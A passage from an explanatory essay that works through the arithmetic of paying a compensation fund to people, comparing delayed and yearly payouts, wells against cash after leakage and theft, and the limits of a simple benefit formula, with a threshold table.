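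If the fund saves up its payments, a catastrophe could also happen before anyone is paid. If the chance of that is 1% a year, and interest only makes up for the wait, saving for ten years delivers more on average than paying every year when the yearly share is below about $20, and less when it is above. At a 5% yearly chance, the threshold falls to about $4. The fund should therefore pay sooner when the danger is greater, even if that means spending more on fees.

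Some recipients would prefer to wait. A family might do more with one payment of $111 than with ten of about $10, because it could buy a goat or mend a roof. An old man who expects to die within the decade would rather have the $10 now. The fund could let people choose how often to collect, since it saves money when they wait.

### When is a shared good better than cash?

The fund could spend $12,200 on a well instead of paying 1,000 villagers $12.20 each. If *d* is the share of direct payments that would have reached the villagers, and *g* is the share of the well money that is actually spent on the well, then each dollar spent on the well must produce at least *d* ÷ *g* dollars of benefit to match the direct payments.

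Suppose direct payment costs $2 per person and loses 5% to theft. It would deliver 79% of a $100 billion fund, or about $9,700 to the village. If the well project spends 5% on running costs and then loses 28% of the rest, as the road projects in Olken's study did under ordinary audits, 68% of the money goes into the well. To match direct payment, the well must then give villagers $1.16 of benefit for each dollar properly spent. The table shows the same threshold for other cases.

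| Share of the money that goes into the good | $100 billion fund | $1 trillion fund |
|---|---|---|
| 77% (a village project, with certain audits) | $1.03 | $1.21 |
| 68% (a village project, with ordinary audits) | $1.16 | $1.37 |
| 50% | $1.59 | $1.87 |
| 13% (as in Ugandan schools before the reforms) | $6.11 | $7.19 |

With a $10 billion fund, delivering cash at $2 per person would cost more than each person's $1.22 share, so any shared good that people valued at all would be better than cash. A larger fund should give more of its money as cash, because a larger share of each payment would reach people. A well that saves people hours of walking could easily be worth 16% more than it costs. But very few projects are worth six or seven times their cost, so a community should not choose a well if officials are likely to take most of the money.

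If 400 of the villagers lived too far away to use the well, it would reach only 60% of them, but it could still be worth more in total than the cash.

Protection against disasters could reach far more people. If the girl would pay $1 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death, spending $12.20 on pandemic defences is worth the cost to her if it lowers her chance of dying by about one in 82,000. A poorer person might be able to pay only ten cents to avoid the same chance, so the reduction would have to be ten times as large. However, developers should not count safety work they already had a duty to do as compensation, just as a chemical company does not compensate its neighbours by repairing its own leaking tank.

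### What the sum leaves out

Suppose the girl would receive $9.76 through Baku and $9.50 through a direct scheme. The formula favours Baku by 26 cents, whether the claim belongs to her or to the state.

It also does not account for whether people agreed to the arrangement. A woman who refuses an iris scan lowers coverage as much as one whose card does not work, although only the first made a choice. Villagers may prefer cash to a well that an economist considers more valuable, and they may have good reasons the economist has not considered.

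Finally, the calculation counts a stolen dollar as worth zero, but it may do harm. Ugandan politicians used school money to keep their supporters loyal. Azerbaijan has about ten million people, so a loss of $2.44 each would give dishonest officials about $24 million, which could help them stay in power. If every stolen dollar did 50 cents of harm to the people it was meant for, and theft accounted for the whole 20% loss, the limit for direct payment would rise from $2.44 to $3.66. The 50 cents is a guess. Bypassing a government also has political effects, though there is little evidence that it makes officials neglect their people.
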